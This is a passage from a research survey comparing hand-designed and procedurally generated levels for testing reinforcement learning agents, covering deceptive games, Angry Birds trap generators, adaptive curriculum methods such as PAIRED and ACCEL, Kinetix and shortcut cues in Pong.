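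People can also change the rules of a game instead of its levels. *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (2023) describes producing unexpected changes to test how agents adapt. In its example, a rule inspired by a person replaces the $200 that a board game player normally collects for passing Go. An agent might fail after such a change because its old strategy no longer works, rather than because of a flaw in how it plays the original game.

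*HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models for hallucination, includes a browser-based level editor much like the one in GriddlyJS. In less than eight minutes, its makers used the editor to build a level with misleading signposts and both a real path and a decoy, each bordered by water and fire. The 4.8 minutes per level in the escape-room experiment is therefore not unusual for people who know their own tool. The *HalluWorld* level is a deliberate trap, but it tests whether a model keeps track of the facts about its world, and the makers describe no retraining on such levels.

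### Demos in which visitors make the levels

Several research groups have put trained agents on the web and invited visitors to challenge them. The Flowers team's *Interactive Deep Reinforcement Learning Demo*, which Paul Germon built at the French research institute Inria in 2021, shows agents crossing a two-dimensional obstacle course. Visitors can draw the ground and ceiling with the mouse, or have a generator with three sliders draw them. They can also add objects and choose the agent's body. Unlike the agents in the escape-room experiment, these were trained with adaptive generators. Visitors can save their courses to a file, but the Flowers team reports no results from them.

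*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, which presents an adaptive training method called ACCEL, has a similar demo with a two-legged walking robot. Visitors adjust the roughness of the ground, the height of stumps, the width of pits and the number of stairs, and compare an ACCEL agent with agents trained by other methods. ACCEL varies the same kinds of obstacle during training. Visitors can look for a combination that makes the robot fall, but they can't draw an overhang or an oddly shaped hole. In effect, they are searching the generator's settings by hand, which a program could do faster. The Flowers demo gives people more freedom because they can draw shapes that the sliders can't produce.

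Kinetix, a more recent project, comes closest to having everything needed for the procedure that Bamford and colleagues proposed. *Investigating large-scale training of RL agents in a vast and diverse space* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a physics simulation in which every level has the same goal. The agent must use motors and thrusters to make a green object touch a blue one without the green one touching anything red. Designers can build anything from a maze to a walking robot with this goal. The team made 74 levels by hand, and visitors can make more in a browser and export them to test or train an agent.

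The web version also includes what GriddlyJS lacked. Beukman's *Kinetix.js* describes an editor where people can play their own levels or watch an agent attempt them, and a gallery where they can share levels and edit those of others. A visitor could take someone else's level that the agent nearly solves and change it until the agent fails. Neither Beukman nor Matthews and colleagues report how often visitors' levels defeat the agent, or whether training on them helps. Because people choose which levels to share, a researcher estimating h would need not only the gallery but also the levels that visitors drew to beat the agent and discarded when it solved them.

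## Games built by hand to trap an agent, and a generator that copies the traps

The escape-room levels differed from the random ones in several ways, so the lower solve rate on them can't be attributed to any particular weakness. Some researchers instead start with a suspected weakness and build a small game to test for it. In *Deceptive Games*, Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues (2018) call a game deceptive if its rewards, or other parts of its design, lead an agent away from the best strategy.

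In Anderson and colleagues' games, the agent knows the rules and sees the whole level, so a program with unlimited time could try every sequence of actions and pick the best one. Real programs have to take shortcuts, such as looking only a few moves ahead, and each game exploits one of these shortcuts. Anderson and colleagues argue that a more sophisticated agent can be easier to deceive because it relies on more assumptions about what games are usually like.

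Anderson and colleagues tested 36 programs from a yearly competition in playing unfamiliar video games. These were planning agents, which do not train on a game beforehand. They try out possible moves in a supplied simulator of the game and have 40 milliseconds to choose each action. Every agent played every level ten times, for 360 runs per level. For each level, the researchers defined a "rational" result, usually a minimum score, that an agent should reach only if it avoids the trap.

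### Greed, smoothness and generality

A greed trap offers a small reward that puts a larger one out of reach. In the first level of DeceptiCoins, the agent chooses between a path with a few coins close by and a path with more coins farther away. Once it enters a path, a wall closes behind it. Both paths end in a win, so they differ only in score. The agents took the path with more coins in 116 of 360 runs.

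The trap's name does not reliably indicate which agents it catches. A program called Greedy Search took the better path all ten times, while adrienctx, an agent that usually finishes near the top of the competition, never took it.

A smoothness trap hides the best solution among bad ones. Many search methods assume that good solutions resemble each other, so they search mostly near whatever has worked so far. In DeceptiZelda, the agent can pick up a key and leave safely by a nearby door, or go through a corridor of enemies to a door worth ten points. Most ways of entering the corridor end in death, so an agent that tries only a few of them has little reason to continue. Only 4 of 360 runs reached the valuable door. In a second level, with coins beyond the corridor and a single exit back at the start, 13 runs succeeded.

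Anderson and colleagues give genetic algorithms, which improve a plan through repeated small changes, as an example of a method that assumes smoothness. But when they ran 25 of the agents 20 times on each level and grouped them by algorithm, the genetic agents did better at DeceptiZelda than most others. That finding is based on 11 successes in 200 runs, all by two of the five genetic agents. With so few successes, the results show that the corridor is hard for planners but not which shortcut makes it hard.

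In a generality trap, a rule that has held so far stops holding. In WaferThinMints, each of the first nine mints an agent eats is worth a point, and the tenth kills it. Most planners coped because they could simulate the next bite and see that it was fatal, and 235 of 360 runs were rational. Three agents that did reasonably well elsewhere, bladerunner, AtheneAI and SJA86, managed only one rational run in 30 between them. Anderson and colleagues suspect that these three build a simplified model of what each object does and trust it too much. However, Greedy Search and a plain depth-first search also failed all ten of their runs, and such simple methods presumably build no such model, so their failures presumably have a different cause.

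Adding an exit to the mint level cut the number of rational runs from 235 to 48, because many agents left before eating nine mints. Those agents still won, so whether they failed depends on whether the designer wanted a win or the highest score. The same is true of an agent that takes the safe door in DeceptiZelda.

No agent achieved a rational result at least once on each of the eleven levels. The overall ranking also differed from the official one. IceLab came first, though it had never placed higher than tenth in the competition. Anderson and colleagues conclude that they could now build a game to defeat any agent on their list.

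### A learning agent in the same games

Planning agents can consult a simulator, which reinforcement learning agents usually lack. Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, therefore trained agents on four of the games with A2C (advantage actor-critic), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The agents saw only the screen. For each level, the researchers trained five agents from different random starting points, for five million frames each, and recorded about 150 games. They also ran six planners for comparison.

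The agents were tested on the same levels they had trained on, so unfamiliarity cannot explain their failures, though it might explain those in the escape-room experiment. The table shows average scores.

| Level | A2C | Best planner | Worst planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| DeceptiCoins 2 | 3.79 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| DeceptiCoins 3 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.23 |
| Invest | 69.6 | 190.12 | 1.0 |
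| Flower | 228.86 | 604.99 | 6.83 |
| WaferThinMints | −6.21 | 8.75 | −5.15 |

The three DeceptiCoins levels in this study are the same problem at increasing sizes. The agents soon learned the better path in the smallest level, took several times longer in the middle one, and settled on the worse path in the largest. To find the better path, an agent has to pass up the nearby coins and keep going until it reaches the farther ones. Random exploration does this less often as the distance grows.

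In WaferThinMints, the agents did worse than every planner. A waiter puts down new mints at random, so an agent that fills up early can get boxed in and have to eat the fatal one. Dying costs 20 points, which leaves a score of about −11. The agents averaged −6.21, so they died in more than half of their games.

In Flower, training past a certain point made the agents worse. Each flower is worth nothing as a seed and up to ten points when fully grown. An untrained agent wanders and happens to collect flowers late. Scores rose at first as the agents learned where the flowers were. The agents then found a circuit through all the flowers and ran it faster and faster, until the flowers no longer had time to grow and scores fell.

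The agents behaved most strangely in Invest, where they can pay points to one of three bankers, who disappears and later returns with a larger sum. The green banker turns 3 points into 5 after 30 time steps, the red one 7 into 15 after 60, and the blue one 5 into 10 after 90. Red therefore earns twice as much per step as green, but all five agents learned to use only the green banker. After paying, they ran to a corner on the far side of the level, waited until the banker returned, and ran back to pay again. Standing next to the banker would have let them reinvest sooner.

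Bontrager and colleagues compare this to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's pigeons, which received food at regular intervals whatever they did and developed elaborate rituals, as if the rituals produced the food. They also note that the run to the corner takes about as long as the reward takes to arrive. The agent may therefore be using the run to time the reward, in which case the habit would be useful but inefficient. Some agents ran to the top corner and others to the bottom one, which fits either explanation.

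The researchers had built Invest to test whether an agent can connect a payment with a reward that arrives much later. They did not predict the trips to the corner, and discovered them by watching recordings. So a human-made trap can reveal a weakness its designer wasn't testing for, if someone watches what the agent does.

Neither study compared the games with randomly generated levels. For DeceptiCoins, random levels might have worked just as well. A generator that was given the game's rules and scattered coins over a short path and a long one would often put more coins on the long path, and many of those levels would be greed traps. But a generator that only arranges objects could not have produced the wall that closes behind the agent, because that wall is part of the rules.

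In *Deceptive Level Generator*, Zafar, Mujtaba and colleagues tried to automate the three traps for existing games. They looked through 91 games by hand and found 31 that suited their program. To make a greed trap, the program divides a 12-by-12 grid into a larger part with safe rewards and a narrow strip where rewards lie among hazards. Ten agents played 25 generated levels each and won between 8% and 52% of them. Without ordinary levels from the same games for comparison, these rates don't show whether the traps made any difference. No agent won any level of the game SolarFox, and the paper describes no check that those levels were solvable.

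### Six traps in Angry Birds

Research on the video game Angry Birds directly compares handmade traps with generated copies. The player shoots birds from a slingshot at pigs, which shelter in structures of wood, ice and stone. Some birds have a power that the player triggers by tapping during the flight, such as the black bird, which explodes. The birds come in a fixed order, and the player has to kill every pig before the birds run out.

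Programs have competed at Angry Birds since 2012. One level in the 2017 competition required two shots, one to knock out some wooden supports so that the stone blocks above them fell and exposed the pig, and another to hit the pig. *The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition* (Stephenson, Renz and colleagues, 2018) reports that none of the ten agents solved the level, although people can easily see what to do. Most agents aimed at pigs or explosives straight away.

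Stephenson and Renz (2018), in *Deceptive angry birds*, built a set of levels around weaknesses like this one. They reasoned that most agents look for a good next shot rather than plan a sequence, so a level where the shot that looks best leads to a worse outcome should defeat them. Their levels cover six kinds of deception. Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Level Generation for Angry Birds*, wrote a program that generates levels of all six kinds.

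The program copies structures from levels made by existing generators. Before building any levels, it shoots at each structure in a fixed set of ways and records what happens. With ten ways of shooting, this takes about 86 seconds per structure. From these records it finds the structure's best solution, the one that kills all its pigs with the fewest birds. If two solutions tie, the structure has no best solution, and most of the templates can't use it.

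Each kind of deception has a template that lists the conditions its structures must meet and the rules for combining those structures. The template for "non-greedy actions" works as follows.

1. It takes an easy structure with many pigs and a hard structure with few pigs, where difficulty depends on how many birds the structure takes and of which type.
2. It checks that the best solutions to the two structures use different types of bird.
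3. It places both structures in a level and orders the birds so that the ones needed for the hard structure come first.
4. It checks that the birds can reach their targets. If they can't, it tries again, up to a maximum number of attempts.
5. It writes down the intended solution, which is to solve the hard structure first and then the easy one.

Suppose three pigs stand on a wooden frame that a yellow bird can smash, and one pig sits in a stone hut that only a black bird can open. The player gets the black bird first and the yellow bird second. An agent that tries to kill as many pigs as possible with each bird will use the black bird on the frame, leaving only the yellow bird, which can't break into the hut. To win, it has to use the black bird on the hut.

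A final module simulates the level for two seconds to check that nothing collapses by itself, then plays the intended solution. Building and checking a level takes 11.65 seconds on average, so the program could make about 25 levels in the 4.8 minutes that a person took to draw an escape-room level. The 11.65 seconds don't include the earlier analysis of the structures or the time people spent writing the templates.

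### How closely the copies matched

Gamage and colleagues ran three agents, all former competition winners, on 30 of the handmade levels and 300 generated ones (50 of each kind). The last column of the table gives the average solve rate on the handmade levels minus the rate on the generated ones, in percentage points. A positive number means the generated levels were harder. "Solvability" is the share of generated levels on which the intended solution worked in a separate test.

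| Kind of deception | What the agent has to do | Solvability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling or falling objects | Make an object roll or fall onto a target | 0.82 | 3.41 |
| Clearing paths | Remove an obstacle before aiming at the pigs | 0.95 | −1.75 |
| Strength analysis | Match each bird to the structure it can break | 0.90 | −6.67 |
| Non-greedy actions | Accept fewer kills now to get them all later | 0.81 | 7.56 |
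| Tap time | Trigger a bird's power at the right moment | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| TNT | Use explosives, or ignore them when they are a distraction | 0.92 | −9.26 |

Averaged over the six kinds, the generated levels were about one point easier. The differences for single kinds are too small to mean much. Three agents played about five handmade levels of each kind, which gives only about 15 results per kind. If one agent had solved one more of those levels, the difference would have changed by nearly seven points. All six differences are smaller than the change two such results would make. For the same reason, the experiment could have missed a real gap of about ten points.

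Impossible levels may also have affected the comparison. Gamage and colleagues turned off the final checks for their experiments, so the 300 levels probably include some that the intended solution does not solve. The two kinds with the lowest solvability are also the only two where the generated levels were harder. For non-greedy actions, the intended solution failed on about a fifth of the generated levels tested. If many of those levels had no other solution, they would explain the extra difficulty.

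Similar solve rates do not prove that the agents failed for the same reasons. Gamage and colleagues also tried other known ways of shooting on each generated level, and between 89% and 97% of these attempts failed. A player who doesn't recognize the trap is therefore unlikely to win with a standard tactic. However, the failure rate can't distinguish a good trap from a level that is merely hard, and it would be 100% for an impossible level.

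The three agents, Datalab, Eagle's Wing and BamBirds, are not reinforcement learning agents. They choose from strategies that their programmers wrote, such as aiming at the pigs or at round blocks that might roll. Eagle's Wing uses machine learning to make this choice. Two reinforcement learning agents entered the 2017 competition and finished sixth and last out of ten.

Designing a trap is much easier when the agent's strategies are written down. All three programs trigger a bird's power at a moment set by a fixed rule, such as a certain fraction of its flight, so a designer can predict, without running a test, that they will fail on a level that requires a different moment. A neural network has no such list of rules, so a designer would have to infer its habits by watching it play or guess them from how it was trained.

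### Who found the weakness

In the Angry Birds work, people identified the six kinds of deception, and a program then generated levels of each kind that were about as hard for these agents as the handmade ones. This suggests that people were needed mainly to identify the agents' weaknesses. Once someone had described a trap precisely enough to write a template for it, the program could generate levels without further handmade examples.

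However, no one tested whether a program could have found the six kinds by itself. The structures in the generated traps all came from ordinary generators. The non-greedy template added only the choice of which two structures to combine and the order of the birds, and a random generator will sometimes get both right. A researcher could estimate how often by counting the random combinations that pass the template's checks. If one in 10,000 passed and each level took nine seconds to simulate, a random generator would produce such a trap about once a day on a single computer, but someone would still have to notice that this failure differed from the others.

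Anderson and colleagues' project began with a discovery of this sort in Butterflies, one of the original games in the competition's collection. The game ends when the agent has caught every butterfly. Butterflies that reach a cocoon release more butterflies, so an agent that catches them too quickly gets a low score. The researchers noticed what this revealed about the agents and built purer versions of the game.

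A program can help find the games that best separate agents. Stephenson, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *A Continuous Information Gain Measure to Find the Most Discriminatory Problems*, used nearly four million recorded playthroughs to calculate which of 108 games best tell 27 agents apart. They measured how many bits of information an agent's average result gives about which agent it is. The measure is zero if all the agents get the same result, and reaches its maximum of log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits, if every agent gets a clearly different result.

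This makes it useful for finding games that defeat some agents and not others, but a trap that catches every agent equally would rank last. It also ranks only existing games, including six of the deceptive ones. Anderson and colleagues suggested, but did not try, using a genetic algorithm to create new games that separate the agents as widely as possible, which would come closer to finding new kinds of trap without human help.

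In *General Video Game Playing using Ensemble Decision Systems*, Anderson (2020) writes that designers can often easily invent problems that people can usually solve but that defeat game-playing agents. He then built agents that combine the advice of several algorithms, which took the top three places on the deceptive games. They could complete a wider range of games than other agents, but won less often at some of them.

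### Training on levels from the templates

If a person's idea can be turned into a generator, an agent can train on as many examples as it needs. Xue, Pinto and colleagues (2021), in *Phy-Q as a Measure for Physical Reasoning Intelligence*, give some indication of how well this works. They designed 75 Angry Birds templates by hand because existing generators did not make levels that require a particular strategy. The templates cover 15 skills, including clearing paths and taking non-greedy actions. A program made 100 variations of each template by moving objects and adding distractions.

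Volunteers with little experience of the game solved almost all the levels they tried within five attempts, averaging 1.86. The non-greedy levels took them the most attempts, so this trap is not trivial for people either.

Xue and colleagues trained four reinforcement learning agents on 80 levels from a template and tested them on the other 20. The two agents given a list of the objects in the level solved about 33% of the new levels, and the two given only an image of the screen solved about 24%. When trained on some of the templates for a skill and tested on different templates for the same skill, the four agents solved only 9% to 14% of the levels. The competition winners, which use handwritten strategies, solved nearly twice as many of these levels, though their programmers had never seen the templates.

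The agents had apparently learned something about individual templates but little about the skill the templates share. An agent trained on thousands of levels from the non-greedy template might learn to hit the hard structure first and still fail when the same choice appears in another form. The experiment is a weak test of this, because 80 levels is very few by Procgen's standards. The program can easily make more variations of a template, but in this study a person made each new template.

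## Agents trained on generated levels and tested on human-made ones

In the Angry Birds work, people planned the levels and a program varied them. More often, researchers train an agent only on generated levels and then test it on a small set of human-made ones. They call this zero-shot transfer because the agent gets no practice on the test levels. The people who design the test levels usually haven't seen the agent play.

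This kind of test measures how well an agent copes with unfamiliar levels. It can show whether training on generated levels leaves failures that human-made levels expose, and whether a better generator removes them. It shows little about how good people are at finding failures, because the level designers were testing general skills, such as backing out of a dead end, rather than looking for one agent's weaknesses.

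### Four arcade games

Justesen and colleagues tested transfer in Zelda and three other arcade games, each with five human-designed levels. In Boulderdash, the player collects gems among enemies and falling boulders. In Frogs, the player crosses roads and rivers. In Solarfox, the player never stops moving and must collect gems while dodging bullets. They studied the human-made levels before writing a generator for each game. The Frogs generator puts the player on the bottom row and the goal on the top row, makes each row in between a road, a river or a forest, and adds cars and floating logs.

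Each generator has a difficulty setting from 0 to 1. Some agents trained only at difficulty 1. Others trained with a simple adaptive generator, whose difficulty started at 0, rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss. For each game, the table shows whichever training method worked better on generated levels of difficulty 1. Scores are averages, given as a share of the maximum possible score.

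| Game | Difficulty in training | Generated levels | Human-made levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | Fixed | 63% | 64% |
| Zelda | Adaptive | 66% | 29% |
| Boulderdash | Fixed | 28% | 14% |
| Frogs | Adaptive | 57% | 0% |

The Solarfox figures come from a single training run. In Boulderdash, the gap comes partly from the scoring. The human-made levels offer 44 to 58 points and the generated ones about 30, but the agent usually dies before reaching most of the gems. It averaged 7.0 points on the human-made levels and 8.3 on the generated ones. Scoring does not explain the Frogs result, because the agents made 120 attempts at each human-made level and never won.

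Justesen and colleagues also examined how closely the generated levels resemble the human-made ones. They generated 1,000 levels per game and recorded the type of tile at each position. They then reduced each level to a point in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Finally, they grouped nearby points into clusters.

How close the human-made levels were to the generated ones on this map did not predict the agents' scores well. Four of the five human-made Frogs levels lay near a cluster of generated ones, yet the agents won none of them. The fifth has a river on the starting row, which the generator never produces. In Zelda, all the levels fell into one cluster, but the agents' share of the maximum score was less than half as high on the human-made levels as on the generated ones. All five human-made Boulderdash levels were far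 from the generated ones, but the agents collected nearly as many points on them. A map with two coordinates discards most of what distinguishes one level from another, possibly including whatever made the agents fail. Justesen and colleagues write that they don't know exactly why the Frogs agents failed.

In Zelda, agents trained for 60 million steps on four of the five human-made levels scored 1.91 out of 8 on the fifth, while agents trained for as long on adaptive generated levels scored 0.96. On generated levels of difficulty 1, the agents trained on human-made levels scored 2.37 and those trained on adaptive levels scored 4.28. This suggests that the human-made levels had something in common that the generated ones lacked, but the comparison used only one human-made test level, and both scores on it were low.

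### How adaptive generators choose levels

The adaptive generator in the arcade games changes a single number. Later methods choose or build individual levels, using estimates of regret.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced PAIRED, which trains three programs together: the agent, a second agent called the antagonist, and an adversary that builds the levels.

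1. The adversary places the agent, the goal and then one wall at a time on an empty grid.
2. The agent and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
3. The program subtracts the agent's average return from the antagonist's best return, which gives the estimated regret.
4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to raise this number, and the agent learns to lower it.

In PAIRED, the adversary earns nothing for walling off the goal, because the antagonist fails too. Rewarding it for the agent's failure alone would encourage such impossible mazes. When only the agent fails, the adversary earns more for an easy maze than for a hard one. In the version that Jiang and colleagues later used, reaching the goal in T steps earns 1 − T/250. If the agent never arrives, the adversary earns 0.9 when the antagonist needs 25 steps, and 0.6 when a longer maze takes the antagonist 100 steps. As the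 agent learns to solve the easy mazes, the adversary has to build harder ones.

Dennis and colleagues proved a guarantee for PAIRED that applies to human-made levels the adversary could also have built. If training reaches an equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the adversary and antagonist together could gain by changing what they do, the agent's largest regret on any level is as small as any policy could make it. If, in addition, some policy succeeds on every solvable level and success always gives clearly more reward than failure, the agent will succeed on every solvable level too. A person testing the agent on solvable levels that the adversary could have built would then find no failures.

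However, training is not guaranteed to reach that point. The adversary has a hard learning problem because it receives only one number as feedback, after placing dozens of walls. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* reports that the adversary often settles on a narrow range of mazes long before training ends.

Prioritized level replay, the method Jiang and colleagues favored, does not use a learned adversary. It draws levels from a random generator and stores up to 4,000 mazes with high estimated regret. At each turn, the program randomly chooses either a new level or a stored one. If the level is new, the agent plays it without learning from it, and the program stores it if its estimated regret is high enough. If the level is a stored one, the agent trains on it and the program updates its estimated regret.

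In the mazes, the score is R − V averaged over the episode, where R is the highest return the agent has had on that level and V is the return it currently predicts. A level gets a high score if the agent once solved it but now predicts a low return. If the agent has never reached the goal, R is zero and the level's score is too low for it to stay in storage. This keeps impossible mazes out of training, along with solvable ones that the agent has never solved.

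Each stored level's chance of replay is

P = (1 − ρ)P_score + ρP_stale,

where P_score favors high scores, P_stale favors levels that the agent has not played recently, and ρ is 0.3 in the mazes. The second term matters because a score becomes outdated as the agent changes.

In an earlier version, the agent also learned from the new random levels. Jiang and colleagues proved that if random levels make up a share q of training, the agent's largest regret at equilibrium exceeds the smallest possible value by at most 2q times the range of returns. At q = 0.5, their setting for the mazes, this bound equals the full range, so it gives no guarantee. Training only on stored levels removes the excess, which is why the agent no longer learns from new ones.

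ACCEL, the method in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, also edits stored mazes. After the agent trains on one, the program adds or removes a few walls or moves the goal. It then runs the agent on the edited maze and stores it if its estimated regret is high. Starting from empty rooms, the program can build a complex maze over dozens of edits, much as a human designer might while watching the agent. This works if similar levels have similar regret, so that a small change to a hard maze usually yields another hard one.

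### Results on mazes and race tracks

Between 2020 and 2022, three studies tested these methods on two of the same hand-drawn mazes. Labyrinth is a spiral, and Maze has many branches that end in dead ends. The table gives solve rates for the 2020 and 2022 studies and average rewards for the 2021 study. "Replay" means prioritized level replay in which the agent trains only on stored levels.

| Year | Training | Labyrinth | Maze |
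|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Random | 0% | 0% |
| 2020 | PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| 2021 | Random | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 2021 | PAIRED | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 2021 | Replay | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 2022 | Random | 45% | 43% |
| 2022 | Replay | 55% | 54% |
| 2022 | ACCEL | 86% | 72% |

The adaptive methods performed best in each study, but random training also improved across the studies, from 0% to 45% on Labyrinth. The most likely cause is the number of walls, which the random generator capped at 25 in the first two studies and 60 in the third, although the length of training also differed.

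A difference in the number of walls also undermines the 2020 comparison. According to Jiang and colleagues, Dennis and colleagues gave the adversary up to 50 walls and the random generator only 25. When both had 50, random training did better than PAIRED. With 50 walls, random training fell well short on only two test mazes, the hand-drawn Maze and the generated PerfectMaze.

For the race tracks, Jiang and colleagues report average returns instead of solve rates. A full lap earns 1,000 points, minus a tenth of a point for each time step. On the 20 copies of Formula One circuits, agents trained on random tracks averaged 341, replay agents 534 and PAIRED agents 19. Random tracks sometimes include hairpin bends, which probably helped the agents trained on them. PAIRED's adversary settled on simple tracks that the antagonist happened to drive better than the agent, and the agent fell so far behind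 that it could no longer drive even the original, easier tracks.

PAIRED's poor results were partly due to tuning. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* describes two changes to PAIRED, a bonus for trying varied actions and a rule that makes one agent imitate the other. With both, its average solve rate on 12 test mazes rose from 24% to 59%, compared with 64% for replay. On the race tracks, where the two agents imitated each other, PAIRED outperformed replay. A ranking of generators based on human-made levels can therefore reflect how much effort went into tuning each one.

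### How much of the gap better generation closes

Unlike the escape-room experiment, the ACCEL study allows a comparison between human-made levels and generated levels that are also unfamiliar to the agents. People drew seven of its 12 test mazes, and an algorithm varies the layout or the goal in the other five. None of the 12 came from the training generator. The average published solve rates for each group are as follows.

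| Training | Seven hand-drawn mazes | Five varied by an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 57% | 69% |
| Replay | 67% | 76% |
| ACCEL | 90% | 90% |

The human-made mazes were somewhat harder for agents trained on random mazes, but no harder for ACCEL agents. The first group's 12-point gap could be chance, given how much solve rates on individual mazes varied between training runs. The results show no sign that human-designed mazes expose many failures that remain after training with an adaptive generator.

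Knowing how the agents solve mazes might help a person design levels that they fail. On large generated mazes, successful ACCEL agents roughly followed the left-hand rule, keeping a wall on their left until they reached the goal. This always works if all the walls connect to the outer one. A designer who noticed the habit could put the goal inside a free-standing ring of walls with one opening. An agent that kept the outer wall on its left would circle the ring until time ran out, unless it saw the goal through the opening. The designers of the standard mazes did not know about this habit, so results on their levels are little evidence of what failures a designer who did know could find.

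The performance gap between generated and human-made levels remained in a small test with lava. ACCEL agents solved 35% of random grids with 20 lava tiles but succeeded in only 5% of attempts at a human-designed crossing, no better than agents from one version of random training. These agents trained only briefly.

In another experiment, the terrain generator for a two-legged walking robot could vary stumps, pits and rough ground but could not make stairs. ACCEL agents had solve rates of 44% to 73% on the three kinds of obstacle they trained on and 12% on stairs. Stairs may be harder, but, as with the coin in CoinRun, the generator can't produce them until someone thinks of adding them.

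### Physics levels in Kinetix

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) applied the same design to a much wider range of levels. Its generator assembles shapes, joints, motors and thrusters at random and discards any level that is solved when the agent does nothing. Many of the remaining levels are impossible, and there is no practical way to tell which. The training program therefore runs the agent on many random levels and keeps those with the highest value of s(1 − s), where s is the agent's solve rate on the level. This value is zero if the agent always or never succeeds and highest if it succeeds half the time.

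After training on random levels for 5 billion steps, the agents were tested on the 74 human-made levels, which the researchers had sorted into three sizes. They solved most of the small levels without having trained on them, and a smaller share of the medium ones. On the large levels, which include walking robots and a pinball machine, they improved slowly and unevenly.

Two possible explanations for failures in the escape-room experiment don't apply here. The agent receives a full description of the scene, so hidden parts of the level can't explain its failures. The generator can in principle produce all 74 levels, so none of the failures involves an object or arrangement that it excludes. However, the chance of generating a working pinball machine is presumably tiny. Matthews and colleagues add that larger random levels seem more likely to be impossible to solve, which gives the agent less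 useful practice.

In preliminary runs, neither replay nor ACCEL improved on plain random training, despite their success in mazes. *No Regrets* offers a possible reason. In the navigation task JaxNav, the regret estimate that replay uses in mazes was unrelated to s(1 − s) and rose slightly with the solve rate s, so the agent spent much of its training on levels it had already mastered.

In Car-Ramp, one of the human-made levels, a car must first drive away from its target to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on this level for a billion steps never reached the target. An agent trained on random levels, which had never seen Car-Ramp, succeeded about 5% of the time, and did so reliably after a little practice. A designer who had watched only the first agent might have wrongly concluded that random levels could never teach this skill. Matthews and colleagues stress that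 they saw this kind of result on only two of the 74 levels.

### Whether small test sets mislead

Some of the standard mazes are similar, so they provide fewer independent tests than their number suggests. Labyrinth2 is Labyrinth rotated, and Maze2 is another maze of the same type as Maze. An agent that can't back out of dead ends will probably fail several of them for the same reason.

With so few levels, luck in training also has a large effect on the results. In the ACCEL study, agents trained on randomly generated levels solved Maze 43% of the time, with a standard error of 23 percentage points over five training runs. An error that large means that agents from some runs nearly always solved the maze, while agents from others almost never did. If one of the failed runs had gone well, the average could have risen by up to 20 points.

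The test levels can also influence the training indirectly. Jiang and colleagues chose their training settings by comparing results on SixteenRooms, Labyrinth and Maze, three of their eight test mazes. For the race tracks, they used three of the 20 circuits. The agents never trained on these levels, but the researchers selected settings that worked well on them. Mead and colleagues still tested agents on Labyrinth and SixteenRooms in 2026, after researchers had six years to favor methods that do well on them.

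*No Regrets* calls hand-designed test levels arbitrary and proposes replacing them with the worst cases from a large random sample. The procedure generates 10,000 solvable levels, runs the agent ten times on each, and selects the few percent with the lowest solve rates. It then runs the agent again on those levels and reports the average solve rate. This covers far more levels than a set of 12 mazes, but they all come from the generator, so the procedure would not have shown that the ACCEL walkers fail on stairs. *No Regrets* acknowledges that hand-designed levels show how agents do on tasks that matter to people.

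Whether a gap appears also depends on the agent. In the 2026 experiments by Gilewicz and colleagues, only one of the two legged robots did worse on the fixed structures than on random terrains, so testing only the other would have shown no gap.

### How long a handmade test lasts

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made up of handmade games. "ARC-AGI-3" (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that, when the test came out, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. These are general-purpose AI models rather than agents trained on one generator, so their scores are relevant only to how long a fixed set of human-made levels keeps exposing failures, and don't allow a comparison of human designers with generators.

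By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026). The games therefore stopped exposing failures on the adapted setup within about eight months. The remaining failures on the standard setup may depend partly on how the model is connected to the games.

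Success rates on Labyrinth also rose quickly, from 40% for PAIRED agents in 2020 to 97% for one version of ACCEL in 2022. Once agents solve a fixed set of levels, the set is still useful for checking whether a new agent has lost an old skill, but finding new failures requires new levels. For simple games, these can be made quickly. At the escape-room designers' pace of 4.8 minutes per level, one person could replace all 12 standard mazes in about an hour, and could watch the current agent play before starting.

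## Tests written from a guess about what the agent learned

A tester can start from a guess about a particular weakness, which the people who drew Labyrinth and the other standard mazes did not do. Two things may always appear together in training, as the coin and the right-hand end of the level do in CoinRun. An agent earns the same reward by following either one, so the tester can't tell from its training scores which it follows. A tester who suspects that it follows the wrong one can build a level that separates the two and keeps everything else the same.

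Such a level usually takes little time to make. The harder part is guessing which cue the agent relies on and ruling out other reasons its score might fall.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles, and a player scores when the other misses. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes an agent that makes its decisions by readable rules about the objects on the screen. The rules compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball, which led the researchers to doubt that trained agents watch the ball. They then noticed that the opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay. The agent can therefore tell roughly where the ball is from the opponent's position, which may be more reliable than watching the ball because the ball flickers.

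Importance maps, a common way of inspecting neural networks, had not revealed this. These maps mark the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's choice, and for ordinary agents they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) tested the suspicion directly in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. Atari games' source code is not public, so their tool, HackAtari, changes a game by overwriting parts of its memory while it runs. In Pong, they found the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed, and the tool uses it to keep the opponent's paddle still whenever the ball is moving toward the agent. The agent still has to do exactly what it did before, and the opponent should be slightly easier to beat because it starts moving later.

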